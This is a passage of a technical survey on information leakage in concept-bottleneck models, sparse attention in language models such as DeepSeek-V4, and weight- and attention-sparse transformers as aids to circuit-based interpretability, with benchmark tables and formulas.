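As evidence, Espinosa Zarlenga compares the largest weights in the hybrid and non-leaky models. The hybrid could have put its largest weights on any of 522 inputs, but for a typical species, more than four of its top five were the same named concepts that the non-leaky model used. Two non-leaky models from different training runs overlapped only slightly more. Espinosa Zarlenga asks why the hybrid should count as less interpretable, and argues that critics rarely say what measurement would prove them right.

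The overlap shows that the hybrid uses its named concepts in much the same way as the non-leaky model, but not how much the 500 unnamed units contribute, because many small weights can outweigh a few large ones. For example, five concepts, each with a weight of 2 and a value of 1, add 10 to a species' score, while 500 units, each with a weight of 0.1 and a value of 1, add 50. Unnamed units can also add more because their values, unlike those of named concepts, aren't capped at 1. The hybrid was 26 points more accurate than the non-leaky model, with similar concept scores and similar top weights, so most of the gain probably came through the unnamed units.

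Debot and Marra had already proposed a more direct measurement in 2025, which meets Espinosa Zarlenga's demand for a testable claim. They run a model twice on each input, once normally and once with the unnamed part replaced by a value that doesn't depend on the input, such as its average over the training data. Their Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of inputs whose answer stays the same. Models trained only for accuracy scored low, sometimes even when the named concepts were enough to determine the answer. Debot and Marra also point out that a model can respond well to corrections and still rely heavily on its unnamed part. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* does not report this score for the hybrid with 500 units.

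They also trained models with a penalty for answers that change when the unnamed part is removed. In one test, a linear predictor used named facial attributes and unnamed units to predict whether a person in a photograph was young. Without the penalty, many of its largest weights were on unnamed units. With the penalty, most of the total weight moved to named concepts such as grey hair, and accuracy fell only from 84.9% to 84.8%. Corrections also worked better on the penalised models. But on a task that required adding two handwritten digits, most of the models with simple, readable predictors could be accurate only by relying on the unnamed part, even though the concepts named both digits.

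An average value may be unlike anything the predictor received in training, so some answers could change for that reason alone. *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models* (2023) describes a test that puts arbitrary information into the unnamed part and also replaces the concept predictions with those from another randomly chosen input. A model that did not use its named concepts would give the same answers after this swap. The swapped concept values are realistic, though their combination with the unnamed part may be unusual.

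Removing the unnamed part of a model gets closer to what an auditor needs than testing how strongly the model responds to corrections. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) found that its model gained more from correct interventions, and lost more from incorrect ones, than a model with concept vectors. The paper interprets this as consistent with less bypassing, but cautions against treating it as a direct measurement of leakage. Removing the unnamed part also has a limit, because it measures only how often that part changed the answer. A score of 60% on the bird data would mean that removing the unnamed units changed four answers in ten, but it would not show whether those units had responded to the bird's feet or to the water behind it.

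## Sparse attention in language models: task performance and irrelevant context

Sparse attention in language models is designed mainly for speed, unlike concept models, so any gain in robustness or auditability is a by-product and needs separate evidence. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on the successor to DeepSeek-V3.2, justifies the models' attention design on efficiency grounds. With a million tokens of context, the larger of the two V4 models uses 27% of V3.2's computation per token and 10% of its memory for stored keys and values.

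### How the models choose what to read

In V3.2, as described earlier, a small indexer scores every earlier token and the main attention reads the top 2,048. Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Native Sparse Attention*, introduced an older DeepSeek design that selects whole blocks of text. For each new token, the model works as follows:

1. A small network compresses each stretch of 32 tokens into one key and one value. A new stretch starts every 16 tokens, so the stretches overlap.
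2. The new token's query attends to all the compressed keys with an ordinary softmax.
3. The model reuses these attention weights to score blocks of 64 tokens, adding up the scores of the 16 heads that share the same keys and values.
4. It keeps 16 blocks, namely the first block of the text, the two most recent ones and the 13 others with the highest scores. The query attends to their 1,024 tokens individually.
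5. The query also attends to the latest 512 tokens.

The output is a weighted sum of the three kinds of attention,

$$o_t = \sum_{c} g_t^c \cdot \mathrm{Attn}(q_t, K^c, V^c),$$

where $c$ stands for the compressed, selected or recent tokens, and each gate $g_t^c$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the model computes for the current token.

Only the fourth step is a hard selection. The compressed branch passes a summary of the whole text to the output, so it is a bypass in the sense used for concept models. A distractor in an unselected block can still affect the output through this summary.

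V4 also combines selection with compression. One kind of layer compresses the keys and values, and an indexer then selects among the compressed entries. The other kind compresses them much further and attends to all of them. *StreamIndex* (2026) reports that the first kind uses four-to-one compression and selects 512 or 1,024 entries. In the smaller V4 model, according to *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026), 21 layers select 512 entries and 20 layers attend to every entry at 128-to-one compression. With a million tokens of text, each of the 21 layers would select 512 of 250,000 entries, while each of the other 20 would attend to about 7,800 entries covering the whole text. Inspecting only the selected entries would miss the information the model gets through those 20 layers. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a newer model with 40 layers. The first two attend only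 to a window of recent tokens, and the other 38 use a revised form of compressed sparse attention.

### The attention gap and the capability gap

A sparse model can perform worse than a dense one for two reasons, which *SSA* (Shen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) calls the attention gap and the capability gap. The attention gap arises when a model trains with full attention and then runs with sparse attention, because its layers receive inputs unlike those they trained on. The capability gap arises when a model trains with sparse attention throughout. The tokens that the selector drops at each step provide no training signal, so the model learns less from the same text.

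The size of the attention gap depends on how much weight the dropped tokens had. Let $\delta$ be their share of the full attention weight. The full output equals $1-\delta$ times the sparse output plus whatever the dropped tokens contributed, so the two outputs can differ by at most

$$\lVert h_{\text{full}} - h_{\text{sparse}} \rVert \le \delta \left( \max_{j\ \text{dropped}} \lVert v_j \rVert + \lVert h_{\text{sparse}} \rVert \right),$$

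where $v_j$ is the value of token $j$. In the earlier four-item example, top-2 selection drops C and D, which hold 12% of the soft weight. The limit is 0.12 × (100 + 12.7), or about 13, and the actual difference was 4.3. This is a distance from the dense model's output, which may itself be wrong. If the dropped tokens are distractors, moving away from the dense output is an improvement.

Shen and colleagues measured both gaps in models with about a billion parameters, all trained on the same 100 billion tokens. Their sparse-only model uses MoBA, which selects blocks by comparing the query with each block's average key. Their own method, SSA, alternates between full and sparse attention during training and penalises differences between the two outputs. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

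| Training | Tokens visible in use | Commonsense questions (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | All | 60.0 | 15.1 |
| Full attention | 256 | 59.6 | 17.1 |
| Sparse only (MoBA) | 256 | 58.7 | 16.5 |
| Both (SSA) | 256 | 60.3 | 16.0 |

The second row's perplexity shows the attention gap. The third row shows the capability gap, since it is worse than the first on both measures. SSA closes the gap on commonsense questions but not in perplexity. Most of the questions are shorter than 1,024 tokens, so they are weak evidence about performance on long texts.

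On some tasks, sparse attention with a perfect selector would perform nearly as well as full attention. Deshmukh, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Kascade* with an "oracle" that computes full attention, keeps the tokens with the highest weights and discards the rest. This saves no computation, but it shows how well a selector would do if it always picked the tokens that full attention weights most heavily. On 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions combine facts from several Wikipedia articles, Llama 3.1 8B did as well with 2.5% of the tokens as with all of them, though the paper's figure caption gives 5%. The first layer kept full attention throughout.

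Xiu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary Study on the Promises and Challenges of Native Top-k Sparse Attention*, found the same on texts of up to 128,000 tokens, where exact top-k selection matched or beat full attention even at low values of k. The model read the prompt with full attention and selected tokens only while writing its answer. They also fine-tuned a model with exact top-k attention to 1% of the tokens, or about 80 in a text of 8,000. With top-k selection in use, it did better than a model fine-tuned on the same data with full attention. Both models had learned with full attention before fine-tuning, so this shows that a model can adapt to selection late in its training but doesn't show that it could learn everything that way.

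Real selectors are less accurate than an oracle. Xiu and colleagues found that the indexer in an experimental version of V3.2 picks, on average, about 60% of the tokens that individual attention heads rank highest. Part of the mismatch is unavoidable because the indexer makes one list for all the heads. The model still scored well on the same long-text benchmark, which they attribute to its size. Their own experiment suggests that greater accuracy also stops helping beyond a certain point. When they varied the share of correct tokens among the 2,048 selected in a smaller model, scores rose with accuracy and then levelled off.

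### Does sparse training improve a model?

Yuan and colleagues trained a dense and a sparse model in the same way, each with 27 billion parameters. The sparse model scored slightly higher on average across nine general benchmarks (45.6 against 44.3) and ten long-text tasks (46.9 against 43.7). They suggest that sparse training makes the model focus on the most important information and filters out noise.

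There are good reasons to doubt this explanation. Yuan and colleagues themselves note that most items in the general benchmarks are so short that other sparse methods amount to full attention, so there was little for a filter to remove. The sparse model also had gates, which the dense model lacked, and Shen and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis by Qiu and colleagues that attributes the gains to the gates.

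*HySparse* (Gao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) provides a rough check on this. Its sparse models have gates, and most of their layers read 1,024 selected tokens and a window of 128 recent ones. The dense model with 80 billion parameters also had gates, but the one with 7 billion apparently did not. Across seven general benchmarks, from BBH to HellaSwag, the sparse model averaged 1.7 points higher than the dense model at the smaller size and the same at the larger. We would expect this if the gates produced the gain, though the two pairs also differ in other ways, including the share of layers with full attention.

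*DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that the experimental sparse version of V3.2 scored four points higher than its dense predecessor in an independent test of reasoning over long documents. But the sparse version had also trained on another 944 billion tokens, so the gain may not come from sparsity. The safer conclusion is that a large model can switch to sparse attention without an obvious loss on ordinary benchmarks.

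### Why a fixed number of tokens fails

The number of tokens an attention head needs depends on the query. *Full Attention Strikes Back* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples from heads that search the whole text. When the current token was "Galápagos", a head spread its weight over many related words. The top 4,000 tokens held only about 75% of the weight, and it took about 8,000 to reach 90%. When the model had to retrieve a single fact, two tokens held 96.6%. A fixed limit of 4,000 tokens is therefore too low for the first case and far too high for the second.

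They therefore use top-p selection, which adds tokens from highest to lowest weight until they hold a fixed share of the total weight, here 90%. The table compares both rules on 64,000-token texts from the RULER benchmark, using a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with full attention. The sparse versions were briefly trained further. Scores are in per cent.

| Task | Full attention | Top 4,096 | Top-p |
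|---|---|---|---|
| Find one fact | 100 | 76.5 | 99.9 |
| Find one fact among similar decoys | 99.7 | 50.7 | 98.6 |
| Follow a chain of variables | 96.8 | 69.6 | 94.6 |
| Find the most frequent words | 84.0 | 62.0 | 81.4 |
| Average of nine tasks | 86.2 | 70.5 | 85.5 |

Top-p comes close to full attention on every task. The fixed rule did badly, and a shortage of tokens can't easily explain why. In the one layer that Zhou and colleagues profiled, top-p kept an average of about 1,100 tokens when finding one fact and 3,300 when there were decoys, both fewer than the fixed rule's 4,096. Some queries or layers may need many more than the average. Still, the fixed rule fell from 88% to 51% on chemistry questions but stayed at 91% on physics, which suggests that something other than the number of tokens went wrong.

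Another way to let the number vary is to replace the softmax with a function that produces exact zeros. One such function, 1.5-entmax, gives item $i$ with score $s_i$ the weight

$$w_i = \max\left(0,\; \tfrac{1}{2}s_i - \tau\right)^2,$$

with the threshold $\tau$ set so that the weights sum to one. In the four-item example, A gets 0.83, B gets 0.17, and C and D get zero. If all four scores were equal, each item would get a quarter. The output also changes smoothly when an item crosses the threshold, whereas top-k selection makes it jump. An item with zero weight still receives no gradient, however. Shen and colleagues describe a 2026 design called DashAttention that uses a function from this family to choose blocks.

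Most sparse designs keep some layers or heads dense because those layers or heads spread their attention weight widely or have to search the whole text. Deshmukh and colleagues found that the top 256 tokens held 95% of the attention weight in almost every layer and head of Llama 3.1 8B, in texts averaging 2,300 tokens. The exception was the first layer, which spread its weight much more evenly, so selecting a small number of tokens there would drop a large share of the weight.

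Heads within the same layer also differ. Zhou and colleagues put the same passage at the beginning and end of a long document and measured how strongly each head attended from the later copy to the earlier one. They let the highest-scoring 15% of heads attend to the full text and limited the rest to the first four tokens and the latest 8,192.

Sparse layers can also use tokens selected by dense layers, because neighbouring layers tend to give the most weight to the same tokens. In Llama, the top-ranked tokens from layer 16 capture 99% of the weight that layers 17 and 18 could capture with their own selections. Gao and colleagues used this in their larger model, where five of the 49 layers have full attention and select blocks for the rest. It scored 62.2% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, against 61.8% for the dense model. A third model, which had the same five dense layers but limited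 the others to the window of 128 recent tokens, scored 54.9%. The selected tokens therefore matter a lot, even though most layers can do without full attention.

### One distant fact or many pieces

A "needle in a haystack" test hides one fact in a long irrelevant text and asks the model for it. The answer depends on very few tokens, so a sparse model should do well if its selector finds them, and in short texts it does. In *Punctuation-aware Hybrid Trainable Sparse Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied their selector to a model with 0.6 billion parameters and texts of 4,000 tokens. When the model could read only the first 16 tokens, the latest 128 and one selected block of 16, it found the needle 84% of the time. With two selected blocks, it succeeded 96% of the time. On GSM8K, whose problems take several steps, restricting the same model to two blocks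 lowered its score from 56% to 49%.

The needle is harder to find in longer texts. Shen and colleagues trained their models further on texts of 32,000 tokens, then recorded the percentage of tests in which the models found it.

| Training | Tokens visible in use | 4k text | 8k | 16k | 32k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | All | 100 | 100 | 99 | 93 |
| Full attention | 1,024 | 59 | 25 | 9 | 5 |
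| Sparse only (MoBA) | 1,024 | 94 | 36 | 18 | 9 |
| Sparse only (MoBA) | All | 99 | 73 | 5 | 1 |
| Both (SSA) | 1,024 | 94 | 56 | 17 | 5 |
| Both (SSA) | All | 100 | 100 | 100 | 71 |

At 32,000 tokens, the sparse models nearly always failed. They must have failed to select the needle, since it takes up far fewer than 1,024 tokens and the SSA model usually found it when it could read everything. But Yuan and colleagues report perfect retrieval from 64,000 tokens with their sparse 27-billion-parameter model. When Shen and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter version of that design, it found 7% of needles at 32,000 tokens. Size may explain much of the difference, but the two studies also used different training data and window lengths.

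A model with sparse attention can fail at tasks that combine many pieces of information even when it loses little performance on a long-document benchmark. Deshmukh and colleagues ran Qwen3 8B with several selectors, each allowed 10% of the tokens. LongBench consists mostly of questions with short answers about long documents, while AIME 2024 consists of 30 competition problems that require thousands of tokens of reasoning.

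| Method | LongBench | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 46.4 | 73.8 |
| Kascade | 44.6 | 70.4 |
| Quest | 44.0 | 25.3 |

Quest, an older method that estimates the importance of whole blocks, lost about two points on LongBench and 48 on AIME. It uses full attention for the prompt and sparse attention only while the model generates its answer, so errors have little chance to accumulate when the answer is short. Kascade uses sparse attention at both stages and lost only about three points on AIME, although its solutions were 10% longer. A high LongBench score for a method like Quest is therefore weak evidence that it can support long reasoning.

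### Irrelevant and misleading passages

There is a simple argument that hard selection should help with irrelevant text. Suppose that one relevant token has an attention score of 10 and $n$ irrelevant tokens have a score of 0. Softmax gives the relevant token a weight of

$$\frac{e^{10}}{e^{10} + n},$$

which is 85% with 4,000 irrelevant tokens but only 15% with 128,000. If the model keeps only the top 2,048 tokens, the weight stays at 91% however long the text becomes. The benefit should be largest when texts are longer than those in training, where a dense model has had no chance to learn higher scores for relevant tokens.

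Shen and colleagues' results only slightly support this. Before their models trained on texts longer than 8,000 tokens, the dense model scored 17.7 on LongBench, compared with 18.2 for MoBA and 18.6 for SSA, both limited to 1,024 visible tokens. After training on longer texts, the three scores were 19.0, 18.7 and 19.1. But without the longer training, the dense model did better on the needle test, finding 48% of needles in texts of 16,000 tokens, against 16% for MoBA and 10% for SSA.

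The RULER decoy task in the table comes closer to testing misleading content, because the text contains several similar facts and the question asks for only one. The fixed rule halved the score, while top-p selection left it almost unchanged. But the dense model was already right 99.7% of the time, so the test could detect harm from selection but hardly any benefit.

There is more room for improvement on questions about several documents. In LongBench, the prompts for these questions include Wikipedia articles that do not help answer them. Each row of the table compares full attention with a sparse alternative.

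| Model | Sparse method | Questions | Full | Sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 27B | Native Sparse Attention, from the start of training | HotpotQA | 35.0 | 43.7 |
| | | 2WikiMultihopQA | 30.5 | 35.6 |
| DeepSeek 27B | Exact top-k, in use only | HotpotQA | 35.0 | 32.1 |
| | | 2WikiMultihopQA | 30.5 | 28.8 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | Top-p, after brief training | HotpotQA | 54.6 | 54.7 |
| | | MuSiQue | 38.3 | 35.3 |
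| Llama 3.1 8B | Kascade, in use only | Average of several sets | 43.2 | 39.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | Kascade, in use only | Average of several sets | 41.4 | 40.4 |

Only the model trained with sparse attention from the start clearly improved, and its gates may be the reason. The exact top-k results are more informative about filtering, because that method uses the dense model's own weights and only removes everything outside the top 2,560 tokens. If that low-weight text had been misleading the model, removing it should have raised the scores, but they fell on all ten LongBench tasks that Yuan and colleagues report. The attention gap may hide some benefit, since the model had not trained with selection.

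Exact top-k also can't remove a passage that closely resembles the answer, just as the driving agent's selector couldn't reject the fake lane. None of these experiments ran the more direct test of adding a misleading passage to the same prompts and comparing how many answers change in the dense and sparse versions of a model.

Training with sparse attention may even make a model worse at ignoring the irrelevant tokens it does read. With full attention, raising the weight of one token lowers the weight of every other, so the model learns to push the weights of irrelevant tokens towards zero. With sparse attention, dropped tokens get no weight, so the model doesn't learn to suppress them. Shen and colleagues predicted that models trained only with sparse attention would therefore perform badly when attending to a full text, and the MoBA model did. Its LongBench score fell from 18.7 with 1,024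 visible tokens to 14.5 with all of them, and in texts of 32,000 tokens it found only 1% of needles. A distractor that the selector fails to remove could therefore harm such a model more than a dense one.

How the selector learns matters too, since DeepSeek's indexer copies dense attention, distractors included. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *SAS*, object that this ranks text by how much attention it receives instead of how much it helps the model's predictions. They train the selector on the predictions themselves. It computes a gate $g$ for each block, and during training the attention layer adds the logarithm of the gate to the block's scores:

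$$o = \mathrm{softmax}\left(qK^\top + \log g\right)V$$

A slightly higher gate gives the block slightly more weight, so the prediction error provides a gradient for the selector. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, models limited to 1,024 tokens scored 11 to 16 points higher with this training than with a selector that copied dense attention. With 2,048 tokens, a frozen Qwen3 4B reached 54.8%, compared with 56.1% for full attention, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. A selector trained this way could in principle learn to reject a passage that attracts the dense model's attention but makes its predictions worse. Li and colleagues tested the method on reasoning, long-document and agent tasks, but did not add misleading passages.

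## Sparse attention and sparse weights as an aid to inspecting language models

DeepSeek made attention sparse to save computation, but two other groups made language models sparse so that people could follow what happens inside them. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (Draye, Lei and colleagues, 2025) removed most of the attention connections from models that were already trained. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) trained small models in which nearly all the weights are zero. Both groups judged the result mainly by the size of circuits. A circuit here is the smallest set of components and connections they could find that carries out a given behaviour.

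### Closing most of the attention edges

An attention edge is a connection along which one attention head moves information from one token to a later one. In ordinary attention every edge is open, if only slightly. Draye and colleagues add a gate to each edge, which is open or closed at random:

$$A_{ij} \sim \mathrm{Bernoulli}\big(\sigma(q_i \cdot k_j)\big)$$

Here $q_i$ is the query of the receiving token, $k_j$ is the key of the source token, and $\sigma$ converts their dot product into a probability. The model multiplies the usual softmax weight by the gate, so a closed gate makes the weight exactly zero. Training starts from the finished model and minimises the expected number of open gates, subject to a limit on the prediction loss:

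$$\min_\theta \sum_l \mathbb{E}\,|A_l| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{CE} \le \tau$$

$|A_l|$ is the number of open gates in layer $l$, CE is the loss and $\tau$ is the limit. The training procedure puts more weight on closing gates while the loss is below the limit, and less when the loss rises above it. Top-k selection would not work here because it gives every query the same number of edges, whereas a typical query in a given head of the sparse GPT-2 has none.

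GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, kept 0.22% of its edges, and OLMo, with 7 billion, kept 0.44%. The limits on loss were slightly higher than the original losses, at 3.50 against 3.48 for GPT-2 and 2.29 against 2.25 for OLMo, although the paper's abstract says that the models retained their original loss. The sparse OLMo largely kept its benchmark scores. In a preliminary test with a window of 8,192 tokens, dense and sparse versions of a smaller Llama model both found a hidden fact with about 92% accuracy.

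Even so, many edges remain. By a rough calculation, the sparse GPT-2 has about 660 open edges across its 144 heads on a 64-token text. OLMo has nearly 600,000 on a 512-token text. That is too many to read through, so researchers extract a circuit for one behaviour at a time.

### How to extract a circuit

One of the test prompts is "The demonstrations lasted from the year 1363 to 13", which the model should continue with a number above 63. A corrupted version changes the first year to 1301, so that lower numbers also become valid. Draye and colleagues then proceed as follows:

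1. They run the model on both prompts and record the output of every component.
2. They rerun the original prompt with one component's output replaced by its output for the corrupted prompt. The drop in the model's preference for a right answer is that component's importance.
3. They rank the components, keep the top few and freeze the others at zero or at their average.
4. They look for the smallest number of components that preserves 90% of the preference.

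Across the tasks, the sparse models' circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges than the dense models'. The sparse GPT-2 needed 9 heads to copy a letter from earlier in a sequence, compared with 61 for the dense one.

Part of this reduction arises because the sparse models have hundreds of times fewer edges to start with. If attention was about as sparse on the test prompts as on ordinary text, even the circuit that was 97 times smaller took up a larger share of the available edges than its dense counterpart. The ranking can also miss heads that back each other up. If two heads deliver the same name, replacing either alone changes little, so both may rank low. The edges also show only how information moves between tokens. Much of the computation happens in the MLP layers, the blocks of neurons between attention layers, which this method doesn't make sparse.

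A closed edge can also still affect the output. According to the paper's formula, the softmax covers all the tokens before the gates apply, so a token behind a closed gate still takes a share of the total weight. Suppose a GPT-2 head has one open edge with a dot product of 8 and 63 closed edges at −8. The softmax first divides these numbers by 8, the square root of the key's dimension, and gives the open edge a weight of 10%. If the closed edges drop to −24, the open edge's weight rises to 46%, but an inspector counting open edges would still find only one.

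Draye and colleagues also traced how features (patterns that seem to represent one concept) influence each other. They used cross-layer transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate the MLP layers using features that are mostly inactive. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five attention heads in the sparse model accounted for 80% of the influence of features for "large" on the answer "small", compared with more than forty in the dense model. However, *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows in a toy model that such transcoders can replace a multi-step calculation with a sum of single steps, which matches the model's behaviour but not how the model produces it. Draye and colleagues used the same kind of transcoder on both GPT-2 models, so the comparison between them is more reliable than the diagram of feature influences for either model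 alone.

A circuit found in the sparse model is also not a circuit of the original model. On two tasks, the two versions of GPT-2 shared only 40% to 50% of their most important heads. An auditor could therefore use sparse circuits to vouch for a product only if the company deployed the sparse model.

### Twelve nodes that close a string

Gao and colleagues trained their models on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. An edge in their circuits is a single nonzero weight. A node is one neuron, one channel of an attention head, or one point where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream, the running vector that every layer adds to. These edges are much smaller than Draye and colleagues', so the two papers' counts aren't comparable.

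Their 20 tasks each offer a choice between two next tokens. For each task, they learned which nodes they could freeze at their average value while keeping the task loss at 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right token. The simplest circuit they describe closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
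2. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron's signal as its key, so the final token attends to the opening mark.
3. The head uses the second neuron's signal as its value. It copies this signal to the final token, where the sign determines which mark the model predicts.

The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Its two neurons and two attention channels have 41 edges in total, so most of their connections are not used in this task. The circuits were also necessary for their tasks, since freezing only a circuit's nodes severely damaged performance. On average, circuits were about 16 times smaller than in a dense model with similar loss.

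Gao and colleagues chose three tasks to interpret by hand because their circuits looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. The circuit for closing nested lists was already harder to interpret. Its six main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and parts the researchers left out of the description have another 1,217.

### Size, sparsity and the cost of training

For a model of fixed size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller and the predictions worse. If the model grows while the number of nonzero weights stays fixed, the circuits get smaller and the predictions get better. A larger model has more possible positions for nonzero weights and needs fewer of them per neuron. But Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, which is tiny by current standards.

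A bigger obstacle is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of the same capability. Gao and colleagues consider them unlikely ever to match the best models. In a forum post, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao says that having to train new models is a downside, but one the team accepts because the resulting circuits are so clean.

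Rewriting the weights of an existing model takes less compute. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, approximate a weight matrix $W$ as a product $AB$ of two sparse matrices. Each unit between $A$ and $B$ reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs, and an experimenter can switch it off separately. They replaced one matrix at a time in models of up to 27 billion parameters. Their circuits usually needed fewer edges than circuits from other methods to reproduce the original model equally well. In GPT-2, they also replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices at once, adjusting the nonzero values to correct accumulated errors.

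The size of a circuit also depends on the units researchers use to describe it. Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that the MLP neurons of ordinary models are as sparse a basis for circuits as the features researchers find by training extra networks. A circuit in a dense model may therefore be large partly because the units were poorly chosen.

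### How much one edge can carry

A few attention edges can still carry information from many tokens, because each token's vector soon mixes in information from others. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) measured this mixing and found it to be heavy, although most vectors could still be matched to their original word. A head that attends only to the last word of a sentence may therefore be reading information that earlier layers stored there about the whole sentence.

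In principle, one vector can identify an entire text. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) that in a standard transformer, two different prompts almost surely produce different vectors at the last token. In billions of comparisons across six language models, they found no two prompts with the same vector. The proof assumes smooth components, so it doesn't cover models with hard gates. It also doesn't show that later layers can use the differences between vectors, which may be very small.

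A single head passes on less than the full vector, but it can still carry a lot of information. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so specifying a text of 64 tokens takes at most 1,000 bits. Each of its heads sends 64 numbers along an edge, which is 1,024 bits at 16-bit precision. One edge therefore has enough nominal capacity for the whole text. A trained model surely uses only part of this capacity, but an auditor can't determine how much from the number of edges.

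It helps to trace the edges back through the earlier layers, because a token with no path of open edges to the answer can affect the answer only through gates or softmax weights. Weight-sparse circuits allow closer inspection, because each edge passes on a single number. In the string circuit, only the sign of that number matters. In other circuits the exact size matters too, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that describing when a node is active then explains only part of what it does. Soft concept models have the same problem when a probability carries more information than a yes or no.

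### How layer normalisation restored suppressed features

An earlier attempt to make language models readable shows how training can get around a constraint. In ordinary models, many neurons respond to several unrelated things. One explanation is that models have more features than neurons and so spread each feature over several neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried to discourage this at Anthropic with a new activation function called SoLU:

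$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x) = x \cdot \mathrm{softmax}(x)$$

A feature concentrated in one neuron passes through almost unchanged, while a feature spread over many neurons shrinks. On its own, SoLU made the models perform like ordinary ones 30% to 50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues recovered the loss by adding layer normalisation, which subtracts the average of the layer's values and divides by their standard deviation. Here is the effect on a layer of eight neurons:

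| Feature | Before SoLU | After SoLU | After layer normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| In one neuron | One at 4, seven at 0 | 3.5 and 0 | 2.6 and −0.4 |
| Spread over four neurons | Four at 1, four at 0 | 0.18 and 0 | 1 and −1 |

After SoLU, the spread-out feature looks negligible. Layer normalisation then enlarges it to exactly the size it would have had without SoLU, so the next layer can use it as before.

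Evaluators who didn't know which model they were viewing could quickly interpret 60% of the neurons in SoLU models, compared with 35% in ordinary ones. They looked at the values before layer normalisation, where the spread-out features are faint. To check the values after layer normalisation, one researcher sorted about 1,000 examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". Weak activations were much more often unrelated to those words after normalisation than before. This check was informal and not blinded, but it fits the recovery in performance. Elhage and colleagues still considered SoLU an improvement, but warned that someone who looked only at its output could wrongly believe they had understood every feature.

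Hard selection blocks this route, because rescaling cannot restore a value that is exactly zero. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small model on children's stories with only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer active at a time. A language model described 100 of the neurons and used each description to predict which new texts would activate that neuron. Its predictions were right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for a dense model with the same loss and 50% for guessing. But each MLP layer adds its output to the residual stream instead of replacing it, so information that the eight neurons leave out can still reach later layers.

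### Predicting behaviour on new inputs

The nested-list task gives the best evidence that a small circuit can help an auditor. The model has to predict whether a Python list closes with one bracket or two. Gao and colleagues found that the model averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far and predicts two brackets if the average exceeds a threshold. For example, two open brackets among ten tokens give an average of 0.2, while one gives 0.1, so a threshold of 0.15 separates them.

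From the circuit, the researchers predicted that this method would fail on long lists, since two open brackets among 40 tokens average only 0.05. They also predicted that it would fail when a comment before a flat list contains extra open brackets. Both predictions were correct for the full model as well as the extracted circuit, and long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar capability.

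Other circuits give wrong predictions. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Jacob Drori, February 2026) replicated much of this work with models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, but the result on the third was weaker. One task used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Rita urged him", where the pronoun should match the first name. The sentences used for pruning always named one man and one woman, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name.

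Drori then tried sentences with two names of the same gender. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%, but many of the 77 successful pruning runs produced circuits that gave it a probability near zero. An inspector who relied on one of these circuits would expect the model to fail where it usually succeeds. Some nodes also had different roles before and after pruning. One, for example, tracked the first name's gender in the circuit but not in the full model.

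Pruning could even find circuits for behaviour that the model had never learned. Drori changed the task so that the right word was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. A circuit of about 30 nodes did this with over 95% accuracy, compared with about ten nodes for ordinary pronouns. Layer normalisation was again part of the problem. Removing most nodes shrinks the activations, and layer normalisation then scales up the few that remain, which makes them look more effective than they are in the full model. When Drori fixed the scaling at the full model's values, the circuits became much larger.

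Drori set the removed nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues replaced them with averages, which may give more faithful circuits. But with averages, the pronoun task needed about 100 nodes. A commenter on the post recommends removing random or deliberately unfavourable subsets of the nodes outside the circuit, so that a circuit can't depend on one convenient combination. Some circuits would presumably grow under this test, and it isn't known whether sparse models would keep their advantage.

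Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, study individual weights without choosing a task. They delete one weight, find where the model's predictions change, and have a language model write a short rule describing those places. Then they test the rule on new text by restoring the weight only where the rule applies. The rule passes if this recovers at least 75% of the lost performance and restoring the weight everywhere else recovers at most 25%. By their strictest measure, 15% and 9.6% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models had a reliable rule, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. Sparsity evidently helps, but most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still lack a reliable short rule.

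### Finding planted faults

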